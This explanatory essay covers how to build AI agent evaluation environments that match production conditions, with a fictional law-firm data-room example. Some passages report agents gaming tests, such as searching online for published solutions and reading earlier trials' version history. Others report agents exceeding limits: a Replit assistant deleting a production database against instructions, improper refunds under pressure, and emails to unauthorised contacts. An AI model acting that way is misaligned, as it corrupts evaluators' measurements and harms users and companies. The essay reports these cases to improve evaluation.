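# Designing evaluation environments that match production conditions

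## What an evaluation environment contains

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools over many steps. Given a goal, an agent can search a folder, open a file, query a database or write to a customer, choosing each action based on what the last one returned. Before giving an agent real work, companies and researchers usually test it in an evaluation environment, a constructed setting with its own files, tools, simulated people and computing limits. Production is the setting where the agent later works for real users. Differences between the two settings can raise an agent's score, lower it, or change which of two agents scores higher.

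### The parts of an agent test

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. The agent harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompt, tools and memory and carries out the actions it chooses. Agent evaluations test whether a model can use tools in a feedback loop of many turns to solve a complex problem, such as debugging software, according to Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. The evaluation harness is a separate program that runs these tests. It resets the environment, starts the agent, and records the steps and the scores. Anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and its agent harness together, as the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

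A task is a single test with a defined input and defined criteria for success. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In one shop task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow either a return or an exchange on an order, and only once. If only one is possible, the customer will take whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save.

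Each attempt at the task is a trial, and its transcript is the complete record, including every message, tool call and result. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends, which here is the contents of the shop's order database. The transcript and outcome may not match. In Anthropic's example, an agent says at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

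A grader is whatever scores the trial. For the water bottle task, it is a short program that passes the agent only if the final database is identical to the expected one and the agent's messages contain both sums, 54.04 and 41.64. No program can check a legal memorandum that way, because many different memoranda would be acceptable, so the grader is a person or another model with a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the output. Even simple programs can grade wrongly. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would pass an agent that issued the return without asking the customer to confirm, which violates the shop's policy. Anthropic reports the opposite error on a later version of the same benchmark, where its model Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a task after it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

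A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so a single trial per task is a weak measurement. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. Scores from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked. The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that one attempt succeeds. For work where users need the agent to succeed every time, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. An agent with a 75% chance of completing a task has a pass@1 of 0.75 on that task and a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 0.42.

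That multiplication applies to one task at a time. Over a whole test, pass^k is the average of the values for each task, so two agents with the same pass@1 can have very different pass^k scores. Suppose one agent has a 75% chance on every task, while another always completes half of the tasks and has a 50% chance on each of the others. Both have a pass@1 of 75%, but pass^3 is 42% for the first and 56% for the second. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks at one attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If its chance had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and much worse on others.

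*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an average success rate doesn't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails at random. Users can avoid giving an agent tasks it always fails, but they can't avoid random failures this way. In the paper's tests of 15 models, reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

### The layers of an environment

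*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's effect on its environment as E<sub>t+1</sub> = δ(E<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>), where the state after a step depends on the state before it, E<sub>t</sub>, and the agent's action, a<sub>t</sub>. When the agent stops, a grader can compare the final state with the one a correct solution would have produced from the same start. *UniACE* lists tools separately, but in the broad sense an environment is everything the agent can observe or change during a task, including its tools. The environment has several layers, each with a counterpart in production.

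A tool's interface consists of its name, the arguments the agent must supply, and the form of the reply. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a call with a malformed argument or an unknown identifier returns an error message, and the agent has to work out from the message what to do next. Designers often write small functions to serve as the tools in a test. Yao and colleagues wrote 15 for their shop, and kept the tools and the database layout as simple as they could. In production, the agent uses the company's actual software, with its logins, slow searches and outages.

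The τ-bench shop's database contains 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The designers had a model write the code that generated this data, and corrected small errors by hand. A real company's records accumulate over years from the work of many people with other purposes in mind, and they keep changing while the agent works.

Many tasks also involve people. Tests usually simulate them with a second language model, which plays a customer from a script that the agent cannot see. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also gives the simulated customer tools. In its telephone-support tasks, only the customer can switch off the phone's airplane mode, so the agent has to talk the customer through it. In production, the agent deals with real customers and colleagues, who may misunderstand, lose patience or reply the next day.

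Permissions determine what the agent may see and do. Software enforces some of them and relies on the agent to follow the others. In τ-bench, the agent gets an error if it tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but nothing stops it from charging for the wrong number of bags, although the airline's policy states the allowance. Production permissions protect the company and its customers, and test permissions must also protect the answers. The agents in *AGIBenchmark*, for example, cannot read the scoring program, the reference solution or the hidden test cases. This precaution is warranted, since Hamin and Edelman found transcripts in which models searched the internet for published solutions to the hacking challenges they were supposed to solve.

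Limits on computing and time are easy to overlook. *AGIBenchmark* runs any code the model writes in a separate process and caps its processor use and elapsed time. *Beyond Task Completion* (2025), a framework for assessing agents that manage cloud computing, adds caps on cost. In production, the corresponding limits are the machines the company will pay for, the monthly budget, and the deadline.

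The last component is the starting state. Each telephone-support task in τ²-Bench begins with functions that create the fault, for example by turning airplane mode on, and ends with functions that check whether the phone has service again. Evaluators normally start every trial from the same snapshot, a frozen copy of the environment's data, because leftovers from one trial can help or hinder the next. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. In production, the agent starts in the middle of other people's work, without such a reset, and its mistakes may last. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

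### Questions with no environment

Earlier tests of language models needed almost none of this. *LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 legal reasoning tasks from 36 collections of data, with many of the tasks contributed by legal professionals. In 112 tasks the model chooses between two answers, and another 35 are multiple choice. In one task, the model is given a prompt stating that the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of US commercial law, governs sales of movable goods, while the common law governs contracts for services and real estate. It must then name the law that applies when Alice sells Bob her bicycle for $50. The model answers without searching files, consulting anyone or changing anything, and for most tasks a program compares its answer with the correct label.

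Guha and colleagues left out long documents because most models could take in only a few pages of text when the project began. One of their sources was a collection of long contracts in which a system had to locate particular clauses. They turned it into yes-or-no questions about single clauses, so the model no longer had to find the clause, which can be much of the work in practice. GPT-4 scored at least 88% on average on these clause questions, but 47.8% on multiple-choice questions about merger agreements.

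In a single-turn test, the model receives its whole input at once and the grader looks only at the reply, so a slower computer delays the answer without changing it. The wording of the prompt can affect the score, and Guha and colleagues gained up to 21 points on some tasks by putting the instructions in plain language, but another tester can copy a prompt exactly. An agent's full input can't be fixed in advance, because what it reads at the tenth step depends on its first nine actions, on what the search tool returned, and on whether a program it started ran out of memory. An early mistake can spoil everything after it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* therefore treats the computing setup as part of the test, so two agents with different resource budgets and time limits are not taking the same test.

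LegalBench is still in use. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's public ranking, *LegalBench* (2026), with 88.56% accuracy on short questions. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), agents do legal work with documents, spreadsheets and file tools, and the best result in November was 27.08% of whole tasks passed. Because the two scores measure different things, the gap between them doesn't measure what the environment adds.

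### A law firm and its data room

A fictional law firm has clients who buy companies. Before each purchase, its lawyers carry out due diligence, reviewing the target company's documents for risks that could change the price or stop the deal. The firm wants to test whether an agent can do part of that review. A typical job is to find every contract with a change-of-control clause. O'Leary explains in *Step-by-step guide to M&A legal due diligence* that such a clause gives the other party rights of consent, payment or termination when the company merges or changes hands. Each purchase is a separate matter, meaning one piece of legal work for one client, with its own documents.

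Before an acquisition, a buyer's lawyers review company documents in an online store called a virtual data room. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven et al., 2026) describes a review system developed with the German law firm GÖRG. The rooms it covers hold shareholder agreements, financial statements, regulatory filings, employment contracts and many other documents. The seller's folders don't reliably show what matters legally, so lawyers often have to open a document to learn what it is. The target is often made up of several legal entities, and a document may concern one, several or none of them. The system sorts documents into 72 types across 14 areas of review, with an extra label for unreadable or locked files. The researchers tested the sorting on data rooms from two real transactions, which held 76 and 73 documents and which they describe as small.

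The firm's agent would reach these documents through the data room's own software. *Using a Virtual Data Room for an M&A Transaction* (Melidosian, 2021) lists the usual controls. The host, traditionally the seller, decides who may view, print or download each file, restricts some folders to certain users, watermarks pages and tracks what each visitor does. An agent that may view a contract but not download it needs different tools from one that starts with a folder of text files. A seller wary of giving trade secrets to a competitor may also insist on redacting passages, according to O'Leary, and a good reviewer has to report such a gap instead of guessing the missing text.

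Tax, property and intellectual-property specialists each review a share of the documents, and a junior lawyer often coordinates them. The lawyers may send questions to the seller through a message function in the data room or, in some deals, through a go-between such as the client's investment banker. The client sets the budget and deadline and chooses the end product, which can range from a short oral presentation to a long annotated report. The lawyers must also know the form of the deal, which may not appear in any contract an agent reads. A clause that forbids assigning a contract typically applies when the client buys the company's assets, but generally not when it buys the company's shares, so the form of the deal can determine whether the lawyers should warn the client about that contract.

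The starting state is also untidy. Buyers' lawyers request documents by topic and send further requests once negotiations begin, and the seller can replace files in the data room during the deal. An agent that joins in the second week will find summaries the team has already written, some of which may be out of date.

The firm could copy the data room's folder structure into a test in an afternoon. Real contracts are harder to use because clients and sellers shared them in confidence. Reproducing the three days a seller's lawyer takes to answer would make every trial last three days. Other features, such as the watermarks, may not affect the agent's work. The firm needs to work out which features of the data room, and of the people and deadlines around it, the test must reproduce for its score to predict how the agent would do on the next acquisition.

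## What it means for a test to match production

A test can reproduce a data room's folders exactly and still give the agent a better search tool than the real data room has. A test environment therefore has to be compared with production one feature at a time. Fidelity is how closely one feature of a test environment reproduces the same feature of production. For example, the law firm's test could have high fidelity in its permissions but low fidelity in its documents.

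### Surface and functional fidelity

Designers of training simulators faced this problem long before there were AI agents. In *Simulator Fidelity*, a 1980 review for the US Army, Hays found that researchers and contractors used the word "fidelity" for four different ideas and often gave one idea several names. Hays proposed using the word only for the similarity between a simulator and the real equipment, and distinguished physical fidelity, which concerns how the equipment looks and feels, from functional fidelity, which concerns the information it gives the trainee and the responses it allows. A flat panel can look nothing like a machine's controls and still require the operator to act on the same information in the same way.

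Agent tests have an equivalent distinction. An environment has surface fidelity if it looks like production, and functional fidelity if the agent must do the same things to succeed as in production. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such environments, makes the similar point that an environment should not only work, but work in a way that resembles its target.

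A test can have either kind of match without the other. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* mentions a chicken breast that medical teachers use to let learners practice reaching blood vessels with ultrasound guidance. It looks and feels nothing like a patient, but it is physically similar in the way that matters for ultrasound.

The opposite combination is more dangerous because it is easy to miss. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes four faults in an early version of its simulated business database. When an agent used a query syntax that the database didn't recognise, it got an empty list instead of an error, as if no records matched. The database ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that thought it had filtered the records received all of them. Every portfolio reference returned the same plausible figures. Finally, a broad query returned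 only the fifty most compliant records, so an agent could not reach records outside its assigned scope even if it tried. This last fault completely hid the behaviour the study was meant to measure. The researchers found it by looking for ways the environment might be protecting the agent, rather than through a failing test, and they discarded 51 runs in all.

The law firm could make the same kind of mistake by copying a data room's folders and file names but replacing its scanned contracts with clean text. The agent would no longer have to notice that a page was unreadable and ask for a better copy. A plain directory without data-room software would look less like production, but it would be a better test if it kept the original scans, locked files and misleading titles.

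If changing a feature would change what the agent does or how it scores, any difference in that feature between test and production is a mismatch. Which features matter depends on the agent. A watermark on a contract makes no difference to an agent that receives the text, but it may hide a word from an agent that reads images of the pages. Whether a feature matters can also depend on other features. For example, a slow search tool may do no harm until there is a deadline.

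Judgement will usually settle whether a feature matters, and the firm can run an experiment when it doesn't. The firm runs the same tasks with and without the feature, keeps everything else fixed, and compares the transcripts as well as the scores. The scores can be equal even if the agent reads the contracts in one version and asks a simulated colleague in the other, a difference that would matter in production when the colleague is away. The firm also needs to repeat the trials so that it doesn't mistake chance variation between runs for an effect of the feature.

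### How a mismatch distorts a score

A mismatch between test and production can make an agent score higher or lower than it would on the same work in production, and it can also rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose agent A scores 80% in a test and would score 60% in production, while agent B scores 75% and would score 70%. The test overstates both agents' capability and ranks A first, though B would do better in production. If the test had overstated both by 10 points, the ranking would have been right, and only someone who needed the actual success rate would have been misled.

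Faults in the test itself can produce the same distortions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from classical measurement theory to separate the two causes. Internal validity is the degree to which a score reflects the capability the test is supposed to measure. An agent that finds a published answer online gets a high score without the capability, so the test lacks internal validity. External validity is the degree to which the capability carries over to real use. An agent may really handle cooperative customers well and still fail with hostile ones.

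Whether a problem affects internal or external validity depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose a cap on the amount of text a model may process stops an agent halfway through a hacking task. If the test is meant to measure general hacking skill, the cap damages internal validity. If it is meant to measure a particular combination of model, agent harness and budget, the score is correct for that combination, and the remaining doubt is whether production has the same budget.

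Kirgis and colleagues looked for both problems in the airline tasks of τ-bench, using transcripts from 13 models. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. Nine had expected actions that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The average pass^5 was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the sound ones, which implies about 1.6% on the faulty ones. The original test therefore understated capability. The search started partly from tasks that almost every agent failed, so it was better suited to finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. Making the simulated airline more realistic would not have corrected the expected actions.

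The sound tasks still had an external validity problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but on 13 tasks where the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline whose customers argue more than the simulated ones would probably find GPT-4 Turbo much worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a prediction, because Kirgis and colleagues didn't observe either agent with real customers.

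### Representativeness, difficulty and repeatability

Fidelity is how well a test reproduces the conditions it copies, and representativeness depends on which conditions it copies. A test is representative if its tasks and settings reflect the deployment population, meaning all the production settings to which the result should apply.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) rates something close to each of these. The study alters the environments of agents that work through the command line, and a model then scores each alteration from 1 to 5 for plausibility (whether the condition could arise in practice) and fidelity (how faithfully the test reproduces it). Across three collections of tasks, average scores ranged from 3.74 to 3.81 for plausibility and from 4.35 to 4.51 for fidelity. The plausibility score does not measure how often a condition arises, and a representative test has to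 match that frequency.

A test can be difficult without matching production. If the law firm filled its test with clauses that appear in one deal out of a hundred, low scores would reveal little about how an agent handles ordinary deals. Difficulty does help distinguish strong agents, since a task that every agent passes can't be used to rank them. But when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, Anthropic advises suspecting that the task is flawed before concluding that the model is incapable.

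Repeatability means that a second run under the same conditions gives a comparable result. It can conflict with fidelity because production keeps changing. In *From Agent Traces to Agent Simulations*, a talk about building benchmarks at Snorkel AI, Feyzkhanov (2026) points out that two agents working on live traffic may not face the same problem, since database contents and tool versions change. A snapshot keeps these fixed, but it then leaves out the changes that happen in production. The law firm can have both repeatability and fidelity if it scripts the changes, for example by replacing a draft contract with the signed version at the same step of every trial.

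Psychologists have argued about representativeness since the 1940s. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) objected that experimenters sampled people carefully but not the situations they put them in. In one study, 25 judges rated traits such as intelligence from photographs of 46 student soldiers. Brunswik measured the halo effect, the tendency to give a person similar ratings on different traits, and calculated how much it might vary with new judges and with new faces. The standard error was 0.04 for judges and 0.09 for faces, although there were more faces than judges. The two figures come from slightly different measures, so they are only roughly comparable, but they fit Brunswik's view that situations probably differ more than people do. Evaluators of agents make the equivalent mistake when they run many trials in a single data room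 and treat the result as a finding about data rooms in general.

Simplified environments may also lose the correlations between features. According to *Keep it real*, a critique of tightly controlled experiments in neuroscience, Brunswik complained that hand-picked variables tend to be related in unnatural ways. In a real data room, the oldest contracts may have both the worst scans and the strangest clauses. A test that distributes bad scans at random would be too easy even with the right number of them, because the agent would rarely face a bad scan and a strange clause in the same contract.

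A designer with a fixed budget has to trade fidelity against representativeness. The same money might pay for an exact copy of one law firm's files or simpler models of ten firms. Suppose that an agent's true success rate varies between firms with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the simplifications raise its score by 4 points at every firm. Apart from chance variation between trials, the exact copy predicts the success rate at the copied firm without error. But its typical error as an estimate of the average over all firms is 10 points, because any one firm may be unusual. Averaging ten firms chosen at random reduces that error to 10/√10, or about 3.2 points. Including the 4-point bias brings the total typical error to √(3.2² + 4²), or about 5.1 points.

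A vendor who wants to sell the agent to many firms should therefore build the ten simple models, but the firm in the example should prefer the exact copy. The vendor would do equally well with the copy only if the simplifications shifted scores by about 9.5 points. Real law firms have less reason to choose the exact copy than the firm in the example, because the agent will work on new matters, not the ones in last year's files.

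### Does a closer match give a better prediction?

The usual argument for close matching has three premises:

1. An agent's behaviour depends on its environment.
2. People use test scores to predict how the agent will do in production.
3. The closer the match between test and production, the smaller the error in the prediction.

If all of them hold, designers should match production as closely as they can.

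The first premise is true only of some features, and it doesn't specify which ones. The four database faults in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* are among them, since each changed what the agents did.

The second is true of many tests but not all. A company that has revised its agent's instructions may only want to know whether the new version is better than the old one. Buyers who consult a public ranking want to know which models to consider. For these purposes, the test has to rank the options correctly, but the scores themselves can be too high or too low. Brunswik similarly distinguished predicting a person's position relative to others from predicting an absolute score, and argued that the absolute score requires a proper sample of situations. Mismatch can still affect comparisons, though. A tight memory limit hurts an agent that writes large programs more than one that reads files one by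 one, so it can reverse their order.

Most of the difficulties are with the third premise, because production is rarely a single set of conditions. Two customers of the same vendor have different documents, permissions and habits, so a closer match to one may be a worse match to the other. Each customer also changes over time, so even an exact copy starts to go out of date as soon as the designer finishes it.

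Copying more features of production doesn't always make a test more accurate, even when the target stays fixed, because errors can cancel. Suppose a test gives the agent unlimited time, which raises its score by 5 points, and a poor search tool, which lowers it by 5, so the score is right by accident. If the designer switches to the real search tool but still allows unlimited time, the environment is more faithful, but the score is now 5 points too high. Closer matching reliably reduces the error only when the designer addresses the important mismatches together.

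Features that make no difference still cost money, and can introduce noise. A live connection to an outside service might fail on some days for reasons unrelated to the agent. Research on training simulators has found something similar. *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 studies that compared expensive, realistic medical simulators with simple ones, for skills ranging from listening to the heart to managing a resuscitation. Both kinds helped trainees much more than no simulator. Nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the realistic kind, and the average differences were 1% to 2%. Hays cites an Air Force study in which a flight simulator with very realistic motion gave novices too much information and made the training less efficient.

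These findings concern how well people learn, whereas an agent test measures performance. A trainee knows that a chicken breast isn't a patient and can allow for the difference, but an agent may treat a test's quirks as real. The importance of function does carry over to agent tests. Another study in Hays's review found that trainees could learn fixed procedures on very crude devices if they could see the controls clearly and the device's parts affected one another as they do in the real equipment.

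The argument supports only a narrower rule, that a test should match the features that change behaviour in the settings whose results it is meant to predict.

### How much to copy

Some testers would still copy everything they can, and with good reason, since designers don't know in advance which features will matter. For example, nobody planned for a storage order that protected agents from their own mistakes. Anthropic recommends that the agent in a test function roughly as it does in production, and warns that automated tests can give false confidence if they don't match real usage. *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design* (Wolf, 2005) collects passages in which Brunswik similarly asks experimenters to resist the temptation to interfere and to take situations as they come.

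Testing an agent in its live environment is expensive, and for some agents it is unsafe. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a 2025 survey, suggests that testers might run a simple agent without editing rights directly in its working environment, but will probably need a sandbox or simulated services for an agent that changes many connected systems. For example, no law firm would let an untested agent message the seller in a live deal.

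Others would copy only what changes behaviour. Feyzkhanov recommends a miniature of the production system, with only the relevant part of the database and imitations of outside services that reproduce the interactions the task requires. In medical education, Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014) similarly propose, in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, replacing the term "fidelity" with "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment", and emphasising the second. *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* adds that a simulation's fidelity depends on its purpose, so a golf simulator needs realistic movements, while a simulator for a purely mental task may not. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to know what changes behaviour, and that knowledge can become outdated. If the firm replaces a text-only agent with one that reads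 page images, the watermarks it left out of the test may begin to affect the agent's behaviour.

A third group would standardise the environment so that results are comparable. If two banks test agents in copies of their own systems and report 80% and 70%, the gap may come from the agents or from differences between the systems. A shared environment rules out the second explanation, but it doesn't exactly match either bank's systems. Feyzkhanov advises using public benchmarks to form an expectation and private ones to decide whether to release an agent.

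The choice should depend on the decision the test will inform. The law firm can use a shared test to draw up a shortlist, since it only needs a rough ranking. To decide whether an agent is good enough for the next acquisition, it needs its own environment with the features that change behaviour. It should also spend some time searching for features it has wrongly left out, as *Intent Drift* did, because the second approach depends on including the right ones.

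### A profile that states its differences

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a way to handle the conflict between comparability and transfer to production. A bank or insurer would produce a standard document for each agent it uses. The document covers one deployment, including the model version, agent harness, tools, login credentials and operating environment. The draft treats an agent with read-only credentials in a sandbox as a different risk from the same product with production credentials.

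The profile has three levels of assurance about production. At Level 1, the institution compiles its own documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, the institution tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs those tests. A separate label for comparability requires an independent assessor to run the agent in a shared reference environment with hidden tasks that change over time. The label doesn't raise the level and, according to the draft, provides "no additional assurance about production behavior". An agent could therefore outperform every competitor in the shared environment and still be at Level 1.

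This separation is the most useful part of the proposal because it keeps people from mistaking a good benchmark result for evidence about a particular bank. The draft also requires each result to state how closely the test matched the real deployment in its tools, data, policies, access permissions, response times, failure conditions and the population covered, along with any known differences. Tests in the institution's own environment need this statement too, since the testing software controls which actions the agent can take. Profiles expire because production changes. In both worked examples, a profile lasts one month, or until a material change to the model, the tools or the controls.

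The draft sets out a method and doesn't report any completed profiles. It lists as an open question which of its measures best predict real incidents. A list of differences also leaves the reader to guess how much each one matters. A statement that the test used three-month-old data, for instance, doesn't show whether fresh data would raise the score or lower it. The law firm could improve on the format by recording the distortion it expects from each difference:

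| Feature | In the test | In production | Expected distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Clean text | Scans, some unreadable | Overstated capability |
| Search | Exact words only | Also finds related terms | Understated capability |
| Seller's answers | Immediate | After about three days | Overstated capability, and a changed ranking if some agents ask far more questions |
| Watermarks | None | On every page | None for agents that receive only text |

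Each entry in the last column is a forecast that the firm can check by switching the feature and running the tasks again.

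## How tools, computing resources and agent software change the score

Researchers have run the same tasks with different computing resources, agent harnesses and tools, and some of these changes shifted scores by more than the gaps between leading models.

### Memory and processor limits

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands, such as building an operating system's kernel from source code. When Anthropic ran it on its own machines, the scores didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the computing setup, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's setup and the leaderboard's had the same resource limits but enforced them differently.

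Each trial runs in a container, a sealed-off share of a larger machine. The container's guaranteed allocation is the memory and processing power the machine reserves for it, and its kill limit is the level of use at which the machine shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's specification, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a trial that would otherwise have succeeded. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed the specification temporarily.

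In February 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that ran the same Claude model, agent harness and tasks under six resource settings, ranging from strict enforcement of the specified resources to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the specified resources, and to 0.5% with no cap. Up to three times the specification, scores changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between that level and no cap, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but scores rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, about 2 points of that rise would remain, which suggests that the extra resources also made some tasks easier. With no cap, the score was 6 points higher than under strict enforcement.

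One of the tasks, bn-fit-modify, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing a large set of standard data-analysis software. This works under a generous memory limit, but under a tight one the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions, which takes much less memory. Changing the limit could therefore reverse the ranking of two such models.

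The effect depends on the tasks. Anthropic also varied the memory for 227 problems from SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark, with ten trials of each. Scores were only 1.54 points higher with five times the memory, as expected, because these tasks need less of it. On Terminal-Bench, the effect had the same direction for other Claude models but varied in size, and Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested models from other companies. It also noticed that scores drift with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured this.

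Strictly enforcing resource limits understates an agent's capability if the production machines tolerate short spikes in resource use, and an uncapped test overstates it if they don't. For public benchmarks, which have no single production setting to match, Anthropic recommends specifying the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit separately. The two should be far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes, but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the specification met both conditions. The benchmark's developers have since adopted this approach. Marten's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* credits the person behind Anthropic's experiment with devising its resource calibration.

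A company testing its own agent can copy the limits of the machines the agent will run on, including what happens when the agent exceeds them. The law firm's agent may have to convert hundreds of scanned pages to text at once. If the firm tests the agent on a powerful server, it could approve one that crashes on the cheaper machines it plans to use for real deals.

### The agent harness

The agent harness, the software around a model, can affect scores more than the machine does. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, reports that switching harnesses changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It found that the harness affected overall performance more than any other part of the benchmark's setup. Both models date from 2025, and the strongest models now score so high on these tasks that there is little room for such gaps. In September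 2026, seven models scored at least 95% with the same simple harness, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

A larger change occurred on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%. The benchmark's maintainers report in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that replacing their standard harness, CORE-Agent, with Anthropic's own product, Claude Code, raised the score to 78%. They then checked the remaining failures by hand, marked eight answers as correct, and removed one task that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. These corrections raised the score to 95%.

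Some of the grading faults were trivial. According to Anthropic, the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, or involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. The maintainers changed the harness first, which added 36 points to the score, and then made the corrections, which added 17. The same corrections might have added less under the old harness, because many of the grading faults became apparent only when a capable agent found correct solutions that the designers hadn't expected.

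The harness also changed the ranking. These are the scores of four Claude models before the maintainers corrected the grading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 was the best of the four models with CORE-Agent and the worst with Claude Code. The maintainers don't know why, but they suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The original score for Opus 4.5 was far too low for a scientist who planned to use it in Claude Code, and a scientist choosing between the two Opus models based on the original scores would have picked the wrong one.

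In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 55 tasks with 126 versions of a harness, changing one part at a time. The agents operated desktop programs by viewing screenshots, clicking and typing. The researchers varied how the model expresses an action, how much of its history it sees, and the number and resolution of the screenshots. One comparison changed only whether the model controlled the computer with one command that covered every kind of action or with a separate command for each kind. Kimi K3 scored 87.7 out of 100 with separate commands and 32.7 with the single command, while Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored higher with the single command (81.6) than with separate ones (28.9).

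Much of Qwen's loss came from small formatting errors. In one task, the model had to insert a sound file into a presentation. With separate commands, it put its click coordinates in square brackets, but the harness required plain whole numbers. The harness rejected the command three times without explaining the error, and the trial ended with a score of zero before the agent had clicked on anything. When Zhao and colleagues let the harness report such errors to the model, the model recovered from the vast majority of them. If a production harness reports these errors to the model, a test harness that doesn't will understate what the agent can do.

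Stronger models' scores also depend on the harness. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 were almost equal with their best harnesses, at 94.4 and 94.1. But across the middle 80% of harnesses, GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 84 to 94, and Claude Fable 5's from 52 to 88. This range matters more than the best score to a company that can't choose its harness. Zhao and colleagues ran each task only once with each harness in the main comparison, so small differences between harnesses may be noise.

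Other results suggest that the harness matters little. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a set of software tasks, the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in trial success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Accuracy barely changed for two of the three models, but the third lost 5.8 to 7.5 points with one harness. Token use changed more. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per solved task in one harness as in another. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness.

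These findings are compatible with the reversals because opposite effects on different models can cancel out in an average. Across 18 matched settings, switching from the single command to separate commands raised Kimi K3's score by 38.5 points and lowered Qwen's by 34.5. The average change is a gain of only 2 points, even though the switch changes which model scores higher. The statistical model in *Harbor-Index* estimates one effect per harness, shared by all models, so it can't detect this kind of reversal.

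How much the harness affects model rankings also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well different harnesses agree in ranking the same models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on a set of web-browsing tasks to 0.85 on CORE-Bench's hardest level, both with wide uncertainty. Even at 0.85, a single model could move as far as Opus 4.1 did, because the figure summarises the whole ranking.

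For general comparisons of models, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends running them in several harnesses and reporting how much the conclusions change. A company that has already chosen a product should test the version of that product's harness that it will use.

### Faults that look like the agent's behaviour

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* measured whether an agent at a simulated investment firm, under pressure from its manager, would email people it wasn't authorised to contact. The database had four silent faults that could distort the results in opposite directions. The empty lists and identical figures could make the agent seem incompetent or careless. The ignored filters could lead it to email ineligible people by accident and so seem disobedient, while the storage order made it seem more obedient than it was.

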